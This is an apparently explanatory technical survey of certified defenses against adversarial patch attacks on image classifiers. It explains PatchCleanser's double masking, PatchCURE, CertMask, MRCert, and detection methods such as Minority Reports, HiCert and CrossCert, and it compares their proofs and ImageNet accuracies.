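Along one side of an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide can start at n − p + 1 positions. A mask m pixels wide covers the whole patch at m − p + 1 of them. Neighboring masks can therefore start at most m − p + 1 pixels apart, or a patch could fit between two masks without either covering it completely. If the defender can afford k masks along each side, the stride s and the mask width m are

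s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

m = p + s − 1

For a 32-by-32 patch on a 224-by-224 image and six masks per side, s = ⌈193 / 6⌉ = 33 and m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, where the last one is moved back to fit inside the image. Combining six horizontal and six vertical positions gives 36 masks. With fewer masks, each one has to be larger:

| Masks per side | Masks in total | Stride | Mask width | Share of image hidden by one mask | Combinations of one or two masks |
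|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 97 | 128 | 32.7% | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 65 | 96 | 18.4% | 45 |
| 6 | 36 | 33 | 64 | 8.2% | 666 |

The same approach works for other patch shapes if the mask set includes suitable ones. Xiang and colleagues showed that any rectangular patch covering at most 1% of the image fits inside one of six rectangles, ranging from 5 by 224 pixels to 224 by 5. With masks for all six, PatchCleanser certified 49.8% of 500 ImageNet photographs, compared with 68.2% when the patch had to be square. Unlike column smoothing, PatchCleanser can therefore handle thin strips even if the defender doesn't know which way they run.

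### The two rounds

PatchCleanser labels an image as follows:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the masked copies. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. Take each mask that gave a different label, add every mask in the set to it in turn, and classify the results.
3. If all the copies made from one of these masks have the same label, output that label.
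4. If no mask passes this test, output the most common label from the first round.

Suppose an attacker puts a 32-by-32 patch on a photograph of a bus, 40 pixels from the top and 70 from the left. Of the 36 masks, only the one that starts at row 33 and column 66 covers the whole patch, and the network labels the copy with that mask "bus". Two neighboring masks hide most of the patch, and the network labels those copies "truck". The other 33 copies get the attacker's label, "toaster", so a majority vote would output "toaster".

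In the second round, the defense tests the three masks that disagreed with the majority. When it adds second masks to either "truck" copy, one of them covers the patch and the label changes to "bus". Because the labels disagree, the defense rejects "truck". In the "bus" copy, the first mask already covers the patch, so the label stays "bus" under all 36 second masks. The defense outputs "bus" after at most 36 + 3 × 36 = 144 runs of the network.

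### The proof

The certificate requires the network to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. A pair may use the same mask twice, so the condition includes single masks. If it holds, and at least one mask covers any allowed patch, the defense can't output a wrong label at any of its three exits:

- If all the first-round labels agree, they agree with the copy in which a mask removed the patch. That copy is identical to a masked copy of the clean image, so its label is correct.
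- If a label survives the second round, one of the second masks covered the patch. The network then saw the clean image under two masks and gave the correct label, so the surviving label must be the correct one.
- Suppose the defense falls back on the majority and the majority is wrong. The mask that removed the patch gave the correct label, so it disagreed with the majority and went through the second round. All its second-round labels were correct, so the defense would already have output the correct label, which is a contradiction.

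The proof makes no assumption about how the network responds to a visible or partly visible patch. The two-mask condition is sufficient but not necessary for an image to be safe. Xiang and colleagues certified 63.6% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Accuracy under attack was 77.2% with 100 attack steps at one random location, and 69.9% with 200 steps at ten locations. Those attacks targeted the network without its defense, so even 69.9% may be too high.

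### What happens to accuracy and speed

PatchCleanser keeps most of a modern classifier's accuracy because each first-round copy still shows about 92% of the image. With masks sized for a patch covering 2% of the image, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 84.8% to 83.9% for a vision transformer and from 82.3% to 81.6% for a ResNet. The remaining errors can come from masks that hide the object. If one mask covers a small bird on a lake, the network may label that copy "lakeside" no matter where the second mask goes. The defense will then output "lakeside" even if the network labeled the other 35 copies "bird".

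The defense is slow because it runs the whole network at least 36 times for each image. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, an ImageNet photograph took 672 milliseconds on average, compared with 16.7 for the undefended transformer. Using only four masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds, but clean accuracy fell to 82.7% and certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. These times are for clean images, which usually need few second-round tests. An attacked image can require all 666 combinations, so an attacker who can't change the label may still be able to slow the system.

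The PatchCleanser paper also gives a faster second round, called challenger masking. It picks two masks that gave different labels, a current candidate and a challenger, and applies both at once. If the result matches the challenger's label, the challenger becomes the candidate; otherwise it is discarded. This continues until only one label is left. Under the two-mask condition, the mask that removed the patch wins every comparison, so the certificate is the same. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so 36 masks need at most 36 + 35 = 71 classifier runs. Clean accuracy is slightly lower because a wrong label has to pass fewer tests.

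Certified accuracy was also generally higher for large objects, and it varied greatly between ImageNet classes. PatchCleanser certified every test image of hamsters and African hunting dogs but only 4% of the images labeled "screen" or "Appenzeller", a Swiss dog breed. Object size explains only part of this variation. Classes that resemble others may be harder to certify because a mask can hide the detail that tells them apart.

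Larger patches need larger masks, which hide more of the object. Against 64-by-64-pixel patches, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 46.1%. Masks built for that size also cover every 32-by-32 patch, so a defender who overestimates the patch's area fourfold can still certify 46.1% of images, compared with 62.1% using masks built for the smaller size. Against 112-by-112 patches, which cover a quarter of the image, PatchCleanser certified 20.5% of images, and its clean accuracy stayed above 80%.

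### Training a classifier to recognize masked images

Because the certificate depends on masked images, training on such images can raise certified accuracy without changing the defense. Xiang and colleagues used Cutout to hide two random 128-by-128 squares of each training image. On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from 39.4% to 78.8%. On photographs of house numbers, it rose from 0.9% to 65.3%, probably because a mask can easily hide the part of a digit that identifies it. The vision transformer gained less than three percentage points on ImageNet, where it was already accurate on masked images.

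Random squares rarely land where they do the most harm, so Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, looked for the worst pair of masks for each training image. Trying all 666 combinations would be too slow. Their method, Greedy Cutout, first finds the single mask that most increases the loss and then the most harmful mask to add to it, which takes 71 runs of the classifier. A faster version starts with nine large masks, then tries only the four smaller masks that together cover the worst one. Doing this once for each mask in the pair takes 26 runs.

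With a ResNet, nine masks and 3% patches on ImageNet, the faster version reached 51.2% certified accuracy, close to the 51.6% from exhaustive search. Training on random masks from the defense's own sets reached 45.1%, slightly less than ordinary Cutout at 45.8%, so the gain came from choosing harmful masks rather than from matching the masks used in the certificate. With the vision transformer and 36 masks, Greedy Cutout raised certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 83.1% to 82.0%.

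Saxena and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on road signs, using networks without such training. A single mask near the edge of a sign caused errors on about 3% of images, while each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. Their small convolutional network certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test, since 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask covers the digits. Under attack, PatchCleanser even slightly reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks. The ResNet-50's accuracy, for example, was 76.6% without the defense and 74.6% with it.

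Saxena and colleagues then trained on random pairs of the defense's masks, drawing one mask in each pair more often from the central part of the image. The small network's certified accuracy rose from 1.7% to 53.5%. Most of this gain may come from training on masked images of any kind, because the baseline network was trained without Cutout, which PatchCleanser normally includes.

### PatchCURE, which masks features partway through the network

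PatchCleanser runs the whole classifier again for every mask, although most of the image hasn't changed. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids some of this repetition by splitting the network in two. The first part runs once and has small receptive fields, so a patch can corrupt only a limited window of the resulting features. Double masking then hides windows of features instead of pixels, and only the second part runs again for each mask.

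PatchCURE limits receptive fields in a vision transformer by restricting attention to small groups of tokens. A group of 14 by 2 tokens covers a vertical band 32 pixels wide and as tall as the image, while a group of 2 by 2 covers a 32-by-32-pixel square. The defender can choose the groups and the layer at which masking starts.

The receptive-field formula used in PatchGuard gives the largest window of features that a patch can corrupt. The double-masking proof then applies to features instead of pixels, and the image is safe if the second part of the network gives the correct label under every pair of feature masks.

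These are some of the results on ImageNet with 32-by-32 patches:

| Token group | Attention layers before masking | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 2 | 12 of 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| 14 × 2 | 6 of 12 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| 14 × 2 | none | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| 2 × 2 | 12 of 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| 2 × 2 | none | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

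The undefended transformer processed 191.7 images per second. The version in the top row is almost as fast because it reruns only an averaging step and a final linear layer for each mask. The version in the bottom row masks before any attention layer and is essentially PatchCleanser.

With vertical bands, masking earlier makes the defense almost ten times slower and adds less than four points of certified accuracy. The bands limit the defense because a 32-pixel patch can touch two of them, so each mask must hide a strip 64 pixels wide, or 29% of the image. With square groups, the patch can touch four squares, but a mask has to hide only 8% of the image. Masking earlier adds almost 15 points with square groups because the network can then combine information from the whole image, but masking first is about 80 times slower than masking last.

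Transformers suit this design better than convolutional networks. PatchCURE with BagNet-33 processed 136.8 images per second, with 70.8% clean accuracy and 42.2% certified robust accuracy. The top row of the table is better on all three measures.

### CertMask and the missing second round

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, try to recover the correct label with a single round of masks. Instead of requiring one mask to cover each possible patch, they require k masks to do so. They call this k-fold coverage. To get it, they write k as a × b and place masks closely enough for a of them to cover the patch horizontally and b vertically. With image width L, mask width M and patch width p, the number of masks is

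N = ⌈aL / (M − p)⌉ × ⌈bL / (M − p)⌉

If all N labels agree, CertMask outputs that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, it outputs that one. Otherwise, it outputs the most common label. The idea is that the k masks that remove the patch will give the correct label and the others will give the attacker's.

Lyu and colleagues describe the number of network runs as linear in the number of masks, rather than quadratic as in PatchCleanser, since the network runs once per mask and never on pairs. But CertMask needs many more masks. For 2% patches they used masks 48 pixels wide and sixfold coverage, with a = 3 and b = 2. The formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than the 666 combinations PatchCleanser needs in its worst case. The paper reports no running times. Challenger masking had already made that worst case linear, with at most 71 runs for 36 masks.

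#### What the theorems prove

The CertMask abstract that Lyu and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026 says they prove that their coverage condition is sufficient for certification. The paper's four theorems cover less than this:

1. A mask covers a patch completely if and only if the patch's center lies far enough from the mask's edges.
2. Covering every position along a line takes at least a certain number of masks.
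3. Covering every position in an image k times also takes at least a certain number.
4. Repeating a simple grid of masks k times uses at most twice that minimum.

Coverage guarantees that k masks remove the patch, but not that the network labels the resulting k masked images correctly or that the voting rule picks their label. The paper reports certified accuracy without stating which labels must be correct for an image to count as certified.

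CertMask's published rule can still fail when the network labels the clean image correctly under every single mask. Suppose six of the 1,176 masks remove a patch from the photograph of the bus, and a seventh leaves only a sliver of it visible. The network labels all seven of those copies "bus". If the other 1,169 copies get "toaster", no class appears exactly six times, so CertMask outputs "toaster".

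A different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the masks over one spot give "bus", those over another spot give "truck", and all the rest give "toaster". The picture could show a bus with a patch on the first spot or a truck with a patch on the second. The single-mask labels are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those labels can be right in both. PatchCleanser's condition rules out this ambiguity. Covering both spots produces the same picture for the bus and the truck, and the network gives that picture only one label, so the two originals can't both pass the two-mask test.

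#### The gain of 13.4 points

The 13.4-point gain in CertMask's abstract is for a vision transformer on ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image, where CertMask reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% and PatchCleanser 62.1%. The paper reports a larger gain of 18.5 points for a ResNet on ImageNet with 3% patches, from 50.0% to 68.5%.

CertMask's figures appear to be the share of images that the network labels correctly whichever single mask is applied. That weaker condition is enough to guarantee an alarm, and Xiang and colleagues' PatchCURE paper reports that a vision transformer meets it on 74.3% of ImageNet images with 2% patches, close to CertMask's 75.5%. In Lyu and colleagues' tests with 3% patches, repeating the same grid of masks six times gave the same certified accuracy as using it once, 78.6%. A test that only checks whether the label is correct under each single mask would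 give this result, because repeating a mask can't change the label.

The 75.5% therefore shouldn't count as a proven recovery rate until someone states the condition on the labels and proves that this condition protects the output. The smaller masks, which are 48 pixels wide instead of 64, may also explain some of the difference from PatchCleanser.

### MRCert, which can certify an image after an attack

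PatchCleanser can't certify an attacked image that fools the underlying network. MRCert, by Zhou and colleagues, uses more masks to certify such images. It first checks whether the image keeps its original label under every pair of masks. If so, MRCert outputs that label, and certifies it if the image also keeps the label under every set of three masks.

If the label changes, MRCert looks for a mask under which adding any two more masks doesn't change the label. A mask that removes the patch from a suitable image will pass this test. The defense outputs the label under that mask, and certifies it if adding any three masks doesn't change it. The extra masks are needed because the proof must cover a second patch added to an already patched image. MRCert can guarantee in advance that the certificate will hold under attack only if the network labels the clean image correctly under every combination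 of four masks.

Fewer images meet these stricter conditions. On ImageNet with 16-by-16 patches, MRCert certified 57.8% of clean images, and 38.7% would keep their certificate under any attack. PatchCURE certified 63.5%. With 32-by-32 patches, MRCert certified 39.5%, and 15.6% would keep their certificate, while PatchCURE certified 53.4%. Both defenses had a clean accuracy of 81% to 82%.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with 16-by-16 patches. Of the attacked images that the undefended network mislabeled, MRCert correctly labeled and certified 35.1%, while PatchCURE certified none. Certifying the whole ImageNet validation set with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics processor, slightly less than the 38 to 40 hours Zhou and colleagues list for PatchCleanser.

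## Certified detection, a proof that the attack will be noticed

PatchCleanser certifies an image only if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks, because the defense must recover the correct label even if a patch is present. A detection defense can raise an alarm instead. Its certificate guarantees that no patch can cause a wrong label without triggering the alarm. Proving this requires only single masks, so more images can be certified, but the system needs a safe response to every alarm.

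Let D(x′) be the label of the attacked image, y the correct label, and w(x′) = 1 if the defense raises an alarm. For every allowed patch, the two guarantees are:

certified recovery: D(x′) = y

certified detection: D(x′) = y or w(x′) = 1

### The argument from single masks

The simplest detection defense labels the whole image, then labels copies of it that each have one region masked. For any possible patch, at least one of the masks covers it completely. The defense raises an alarm if any copy's label differs from the whole image's. The defender certifies a clean image if the network labels every masked copy correctly. As in the proof for ScaleCert, if an attacker then adds a patch, the copy whose mask hides it still gets the correct label, so any wrong label for the whole image raises the alarm.

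A parked detection guarantee can hold for an image even when recovery fails. Suppose the network labels a photograph of a bus correctly under each of 36 masks, but labels it "truck" when one mask hides the windows and another hides the door. An attacker covers the windows with a patch that produces "truck" whenever any part of it is visible, and only one mask hides it completely. The whole image and 35 of the masked copies now get "truck", while the copy with the patch hidden gets "bus". The detection defense raises an alarm because the labels disagree. PatchCleanser adds second masks to the "bus" copy, gets "truck" when one of them hides the door, and rejects "bus". It then falls back on the majority label and outputs "truck".

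### Minority Reports

McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) introduced this argument in *Minority Reports Defense*. Their version tolerates some mistakes by the network. They use a mask two pixels wider than the patch and move it across the image one pixel at a time. For a 5-by-5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image, this gives 26 × 26 = 676 masked copies. Wherever the patch is, there is a 3-by-3 block of neighboring copies that each hide it completely.

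In the basic version, each 3-by-3 block votes for a class if all nine copies have that label, and otherwise abstains. The defense raises an alarm if two classes receive votes. A single mislabeled copy can't cause a false alarm, because it only makes its block abstain. The defender certifies a clean image if every block votes for the correct class. Under attack, the block that hides the patch still votes for the correct class, so a vote for any other class triggers the alarm.

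In the full version, a block votes for a class if the network's average confidence in that class, excluding the lowest of the nine values, reaches a threshold. With a higher threshold, fewer blocks vote, which reduces both false alarms and certificates. Clean accuracy counts a false alarm as an error. On CIFAR-10, one setting had 92.4% clean accuracy and certified 43.8% of images, while another had 78.8% clean accuracy and certified 77.6%. The network labeled 92.5% of unmasked images correctly, so false alarms probably account for most of the drop to 78.8%.

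Moving the mask one pixel at a time is impractical on ImageNet, where a 32-by-32 patch would require 36,481 masked copies of each photograph. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of almost a month for the whole test. Later defenses such as PatchCensor and ViP use a vision transformer and far fewer masks, and they require the same prediction for every copy. In CrossCert's ImageNet tests, with patches covering 2% of each image, PatchCensor certified 66.2% of images and ViP 74.0%.

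### HiCert and images whose masked copies disagree

The simple rule can't certify an image if even one masked copy gets a wrong label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with a 50 km/h sign. The network labeled the sign correctly, but labeled some masked copies "100 km/h". An attacker could put a patch under one of those masks and make the network label the whole image and all its masked copies "100 km/h", which would raise no alarm because the labels agree.

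Their defense, HiCert, relies on the observation that the network usually has low confidence in such mistaken labels. It uses a confidence threshold τ in two rules:

- The defender certifies a clean image if every masked copy gets either the correct label or a wrong label with confidence below τ.
- The defense raises an alarm if any masked copy disagrees with the whole image, or agrees with it but has confidence below τ.

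This works because the copy that hides the patch is the same before and after the attack. If that copy's label is correct, it disagrees with any wrong label for the whole image, which triggers the alarm. If its label is wrong, its confidence is below τ, which triggers the alarm either way.

PatchGuard++, an earlier detection defense, uses confidence in the opposite way and ignores disagreeing copies unless their confidence is above τ. Zhou and colleagues compared the rules on ImageNet with 32-by-32 patches, 36 masks and the same vision transformer, which had a clean accuracy of 82.5% before counting alarms:

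| Alarm rule | Certified accuracy | Certified, with no alarm on the clean image | False alarms among correctly labeled images | Accuracy when there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0.7% | 82.7% |
| All copies must agree | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% | 91.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% | 94.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% | 97.5% |
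| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 83.4% | 98.6% |

With τ at 0.8, HiCert certifies 12.7 percentage points more images than the simple rule. Attacks on the additional images can no longer go unnoticed. These images all have a mislabeled copy, so they set off a false alarm under either rule. HiCert also raises false alarms on another 26.9% of the test images, which the simple rule certifies without raising an alarm. With τ at 1, HiCert would certify every image and raise an alarm on every image, so high certified accuracy alone does not show that a detector is useful.

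The gain also depends on the network. With a different vision transformer and τ at 0.8, HiCert raised certified accuracy only from 64.9% to 70.1%.

#### Images the network already mislabels

HiCert can also certify images that the network misclassifies even without a patch. For these images, it guarantees that the alarm goes off on the clean image and on every attacked version that the network still misclassifies. With τ at 0.8, HiCert certified about two thirds of the 8,751 ImageNet images that the network misclassified, while the simple rule could certify only one.

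An attacker may want to stop an alarm without changing the label. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes a cliff warning for a sign lifting the speed limit. The defense might raise an alarm on the clean sign, but a patch could stop the alarm while keeping the wrong label. PatchCensor and ViP are guaranteed to raise an alarm only when a patch changes the label, so the guarantee doesn't cover this attack.

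#### Tests with real patches

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with patches 32, 64 and 96 pixels wide, optimized against the undefended network. At every size, the attack got a wrong label past the simple rule on more than a quarter of the images and past HiCert on fewer than a fifth. With 32-pixel patches, it succeeded on almost every image that the simple rule couldn't certify, so on ImageNet a missing certificate usually reflects a real weakness. These counts include images that the network mislabels even without a patch, where the attacker only has to avoid the alarm.

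The images that HiCert can't certify even with a high threshold often show two objects, or one object with a detail that is crucial to identifying it. For example, when a mask hid the dial of a combination lock, the network labeled the image "padlock" with 95% confidence.

### What the system does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system has a safe alternative to acting on the label. Zhou and colleagues suggest a checkpoint where inspectors give less scrutiny to people or objects that an image classifier recognizes without an alarm. All others get the usual inspection, so a false alarm causes delay but doesn't make the checkpoint less safe. But a car approaching a road sign may not be able to stop or wait for a person to check the picture.

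The fallback also has to handle a large share of clean images. In the ImageNet test, the simple rule raised an alarm on about 24% of all clean images, and HiCert with τ at 0.8 did so on about 57%. Some of these alarms are useful because they catch images that the network mislabels. Zhou and colleagues suggest taking several pictures of the same object before deciding, which might reduce unnecessary alarms.

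Detection takes less computation than PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking. The network alone took 4 milliseconds per image, while HiCert took 20 milliseconds with four masks and 155 with 36. Using four masks instead of 36 raised the false-alarm rate by only about 5%.

Xiang and colleagues point out in the PatchCleanser paper that an attacker can also set off the alarm deliberately, forcing Minority Reports to abstain every time. A sticker could then keep a checkpoint on manual inspection all day without causing any wrong labels.

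### CrossCert, which can rule out the alarm

CrossCert addresses forced alarms by running two recovery defenses, PatchCleanser and a voting defense similar to derandomized smoothing. It outputs PatchCleanser's label and raises an alarm if the two defenses disagree or if PatchCleanser falls back on the majority label. To make the fallback alarm reliable, Zhou and colleagues changed PatchCleanser's second round to test every mask, not only those whose labels differ from the majority.

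If both defenses certify an image and give it the same label, no patch can change either label or trigger the alarm by making the defenses disagree. Zhou and colleagues call this unwavering certification.

For detection, it is enough that one defense certifies the image and both give the clean image the same label. If an attack changes the other defense's label, the disagreement triggers the alarm. CrossCert can also certify some images that neither defense certifies alone. For each patch position, it lists the wrong labels that an attacker might get from each defense. If the two lists have no label in common at any position, the attacker can't make both defenses give the same wrong label. This analysis raised certified detection on ImageNet from 61.1% to 63.2% against patches covering 2% of the image.

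CrossCert had these results on ImageNet with a vision transformer:

| Patch | Clean accuracy | Certified detection | Certified recovery | Correct label and no alarm guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.7% | 67.8% | 61.9% | 44.7% |
| 2% | 81.8% | 63.2% | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| 3% | 81.6% | 59.5% | 54.6% | 35.5% |

An attacker using a 2% patch can neither change the label nor set off the alarm on about half of the correctly labeled images. The voting defense probably limits this figure, since it by itself certified only 41.2% of images in the later MRCert tests. Running both defenses is also slow, taking about 41 hours to certify the ImageNet validation set.

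### MRCert and pictures that may already contain a patch

The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that a label is correct. The detection guarantee applies only if the defender could have certified the clean image, but a camera may deliver only the attacked one. For example, the simple rule can't distinguish the altered 50 km/h sign from a clean picture whose copies all agree.

MRCert avoids this problem for pictures with at most one patch, because it can certify the picture the camera delivers. It is a recovery defense, so its certificate covers the label itself. Zhou and colleagues note that MRCert's four-mask condition for keeping a certificate under attack is also the condition PatchCURE would need to protect a clean image against two patches.

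A defense that can certify attacked pictures labels fewer of them correctly. When Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with 32-by-32 patches, the undefended network mislabeled all of them. PatchCURE recovered the correct label for 62.2% but could certify none. MRCert recovered 49.0% and certified 24.8%.

A system that treated every uncertified picture as an alarm would often use its fallback. With MRCert set up for 32-by-32 patches, only 39.5% of clean ImageNet pictures were both correctly labeled and certified.

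### Comparing detection with recovery

In Minority Reports, McCoyd and colleagues certified 43.8% of CIFAR-10 images, but their guarantee is different from the one Chiang and colleagues certified for 30.3% of images using interval bounds. The 30.3% is the share of images guaranteed to keep the correct label under attack. Minority Reports doesn't guarantee a correct label for any image under attack, because the alarm may go off instead. McCoyd and colleagues still compared the two figures and considered their result significantly better.

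A detection figure can be higher than a recovery figure without the underlying network or masks being any better. CrossCert certifies 63.2% of ImageNet images for detection and 57.8% for recovery with the same system. Any image certified for recovery also meets the detection guarantee, because its label can't become wrong.

False alarms further complicate the comparison. Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports and PatchCleanser with the same masks on ImageNet, against patches covering 2% of the image. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of images, compared with about 62% for PatchCleanser. But when they adjusted Minority Reports to have a clean accuracy of around 84%, similar to PatchCleanser's, it certified only about 60%, roughly as many as PatchCleanser, which guaranteed the correct label on its certified images without any alarms.

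Detection papers also define certified accuracy differently. Minority Reports, PatchGuard++ and ScaleCert exclude clean images that set off a false alarm, while CrossCert and HiCert include them. Under the stricter definition, HiCert's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls from 82.0% to 42.4%, below the 69.3% for the simple rule that all copies must agree.

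## Clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet compared

Recovery is much harder to certify on ImageNet than on the smaller datasets. Against patches covering 2% of the image, Clipped BagNet, column smoothing and PatchGuard certify 60.9%, 79.1% and 86.7% of images on ImageNette, which has ten classes, but only 7.1%, 14.0% and 26.0% on ImageNet, which has a thousand.

The table compares recovery defenses on ImageNet against square patches of three sizes. The share of correct predictions that are certified is for 2% patches, and times are in seconds for 1,024 images.

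| Defense | Clean | Certified, 1% | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% | Certified share of correct predictions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% | 14% | 3.05 |
| Column smoothing, original ResNet-50 | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% | 32% | 149.5 |
| Column smoothing, retrained ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 36% | 149.5 |
| PatchGuard, BagNet-17 | 55.1%, 54.6%, 54.1% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% | 48% | 3.05 |
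| BagCert | 45.3% | – | 22.9% | – | 51% | 8.6 |
| Column smoothing, ViT-B | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 55% | 31.5 |
| Column smoothing, ViT-B, every tenth column | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 54% | 3.2 |
| PatchCURE, fastest setting | 78.3% | – | 44.2% | – | 56% | 5.4 |
| PatchCURE, slowest setting | 82.5% | – | 61.6% | – | 75% | 512 |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9% | 68.2% | 62.1% | 58.1% | 74% | 688 |
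| CertMask, vision transformer | – | – | 75.5% (not proved) | – | – | – |

PatchGuard has three clean accuracies because Xiang and colleagues set up a separate model for each patch size. Metzen and Yatsura show BagCert's clean accuracy only in a graph, so the 45.3% is approximate. PatchCleanser's 1% figure comes from a sample of 500 photographs, and its 3% figure comes from a test by Saha and colleagues in which clean accuracy was 83.1%. Lyu and colleagues report the 75.5% for CertMask, but their theorems don't prove that it recovers the correct label on those images.

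Among the proved results, PatchCleanser and the slowest version of PatchCURE are far ahead.

Many of PatchGuard's failures to certify an ImageNet image involve a single competing class. Xiang and colleagues also calculated how often PatchGuard can guarantee that the correct class stays among the highest-scoring few. Against 2% patches, it guarantees first place for 26.0% of images, first or second place for 43.8%, and a place in the top five for 52.9%. About 18% of images therefore went uncertified because a patch might raise one wrong class, but no more than one at a time, above the correct class. ImageNet has many groups of similar classes, such as dog breeds, while ImageNette has none.

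### Clipped BagNet against column smoothing

Clipped BagNet and the original column smoothing both appeared in 2020. Clipped BagNet was 5.1 percentage points more accurate on clean images and about 50 times faster. But its certified accuracy was lower by 4.3 points against 1% patches, 6.9 points against 2% patches and 8.1 points against 3% patches. With 3% patches, it certified 6% of its correct predictions, compared with 25% for column smoothing.

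As on ImageNette, the gap widens because the lead that Clipped BagNet needs grows faster with patch size.

PatchGuard largely removed the need to choose between the two defenses. It uses the same kind of network as Clipped BagNet and is almost as fast, but it is more accurate on clean images than either defense and certifies more images at every patch size in the table.

Column smoothing later became fast as well. With ViT-B and every tenth column, it takes 3.2 seconds, about the same as Clipped BagNet. Its clean accuracy is 19 points higher, and it certifies 36.9% of images against 2% patches, compared with 7.1% for Clipped BagNet. Using fewer columns barely lowers certified accuracy against 2% patches, but against 1% patches it lowers it from 43.8% to 36.9% because of rounding.

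Even the weak early results improved on the defenses without proofs. Levine and Feizi point out that their certified accuracy of 13.9% roughly equals the 14% that Local Gradient Smoothing scored under the attack by Chiang and colleagues, with patches of the same size. Only the 13.9% is guaranteed, but their column smoothing had lower clean accuracy, about 44% compared with 71% for Local Gradient Smoothing.

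### How common attacks must be for a defense to pay off

A defense that loses clean accuracy makes extra mistakes on every ordinary day. Whether the protection is worth this depends partly on how many images an attacker reaches. Let u be the clean accuracy of an undefended network, c the defense's clean accuracy, r its certified accuracy, and q the share of images with a patch. Suppose that a patch always fools the undefended network, and that the defense gets an attacked image right only if it has a certificate. The undefended network's overall accuracy is then u(1 − q), and the defense's is c(1 − q) + rq. The two are equal when

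q = (u − c) / (u − c + r)

With 2% patches, and an undefended network of a similar kind for comparison, this gives:

| Defense | Undefended network | Clean accuracy lost | Share of attacked images at which the defense breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | ResNet-50, 76.1% | 26.6 points | 79% |
| Column smoothing, original | ResNet-50, 76.1% | 31.7 points | 69% |
| PatchGuard | ResNet-50, 76.1% | 21.5 points | 45% |
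| Column smoothing, ViT-B | ViT-B, 81.8% | 12.5 points | 25% |
| PatchCleanser | vision transformer, 84.8% | 0.9 points | 1.4% |

By this measure, the original column smoothing is worth using only where most images carry a patch, which is hard to imagine outside a laboratory. PatchCleanser is worth using if slightly more than one image in 70 carries one. Higher clean accuracy contributed as much to this improvement as higher certified accuracy did.

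The calculation counts every mistake equally. If an error caused by an attacker does more harm than an ordinary one, as it might at a security checkpoint, the defense is worth using at a lower attack rate. The defense probably also labels some attacked images correctly without a certificate, which would lower that rate further.

### Architecture, training and proof

A defense's certified accuracy depends on its network, how that network was trained, and how much the proof overestimates what the attacker can do. Published comparisons usually vary more than one of these factors at once, but a few experiments separate their effects.

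#### The network

Much of the clean accuracy that the BagNet defenses lose comes from using BagNet itself. Without a defense, ResNet-50 scores 76.1% on ImageNet and BagNet-17 scores 56.5%. PatchGuard's masking lowers BagNet's accuracy by about two more points, and Clipped BagNet's clipping lowers it by seven. The same clipping lowered accuracy by only about one point on ImageNette, so the top class's smaller lead on ImageNet evidently makes the network more sensitive to clipping.

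Salman and colleagues found that column smoothing reduced clean accuracy by 24.7 percentage points for ResNet-50, 16.2 for ViT-S and 12.4 for ViT-B.

The transformers' advantage doesn't come from size. ViT-S, with 22 million weights, certified 31.6% of images against 2% patches, while WRN-101-2, a very wide ResNet with 126 million weights, certified 28.1%. ViT-S also ran about 50 times faster.

#### Training

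Changes in training account for more of the improvement in column smoothing than the switch to transformers. The best ViT-S result against 2% patches, about 33%, is 19 points above the original ResNet-50's. About 13 of those points came from retraining ResNet-50, which reached 18.3% with early stopping and about 27% with both early stopping and wider training columns.

With 19-pixel columns, the smaller ResNet-18 certified 19.8% of images against 2% patches, compared with 18.3% for ResNet-50. This is another sign that training was limiting ResNet-50's accuracy.

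Early stopping may not be the only cause of the increase from 14.0% to 18.3%, because Salman and colleagues also used smaller images and narrower columns.

Training mattered even more for PatchGuard. With ordinary training, its BagNet-17 had 54.4% clean accuracy and certified 13.3% of ImageNet images against 2% patches. Extra training that hid the strongest evidence for the correct class left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 54.6% but raised certified accuracy to 26.0%, so the certified share of correct predictions rose from 24% to 48%. Without this training, PatchGuard would have certified slightly fewer images than the original column smoothing.

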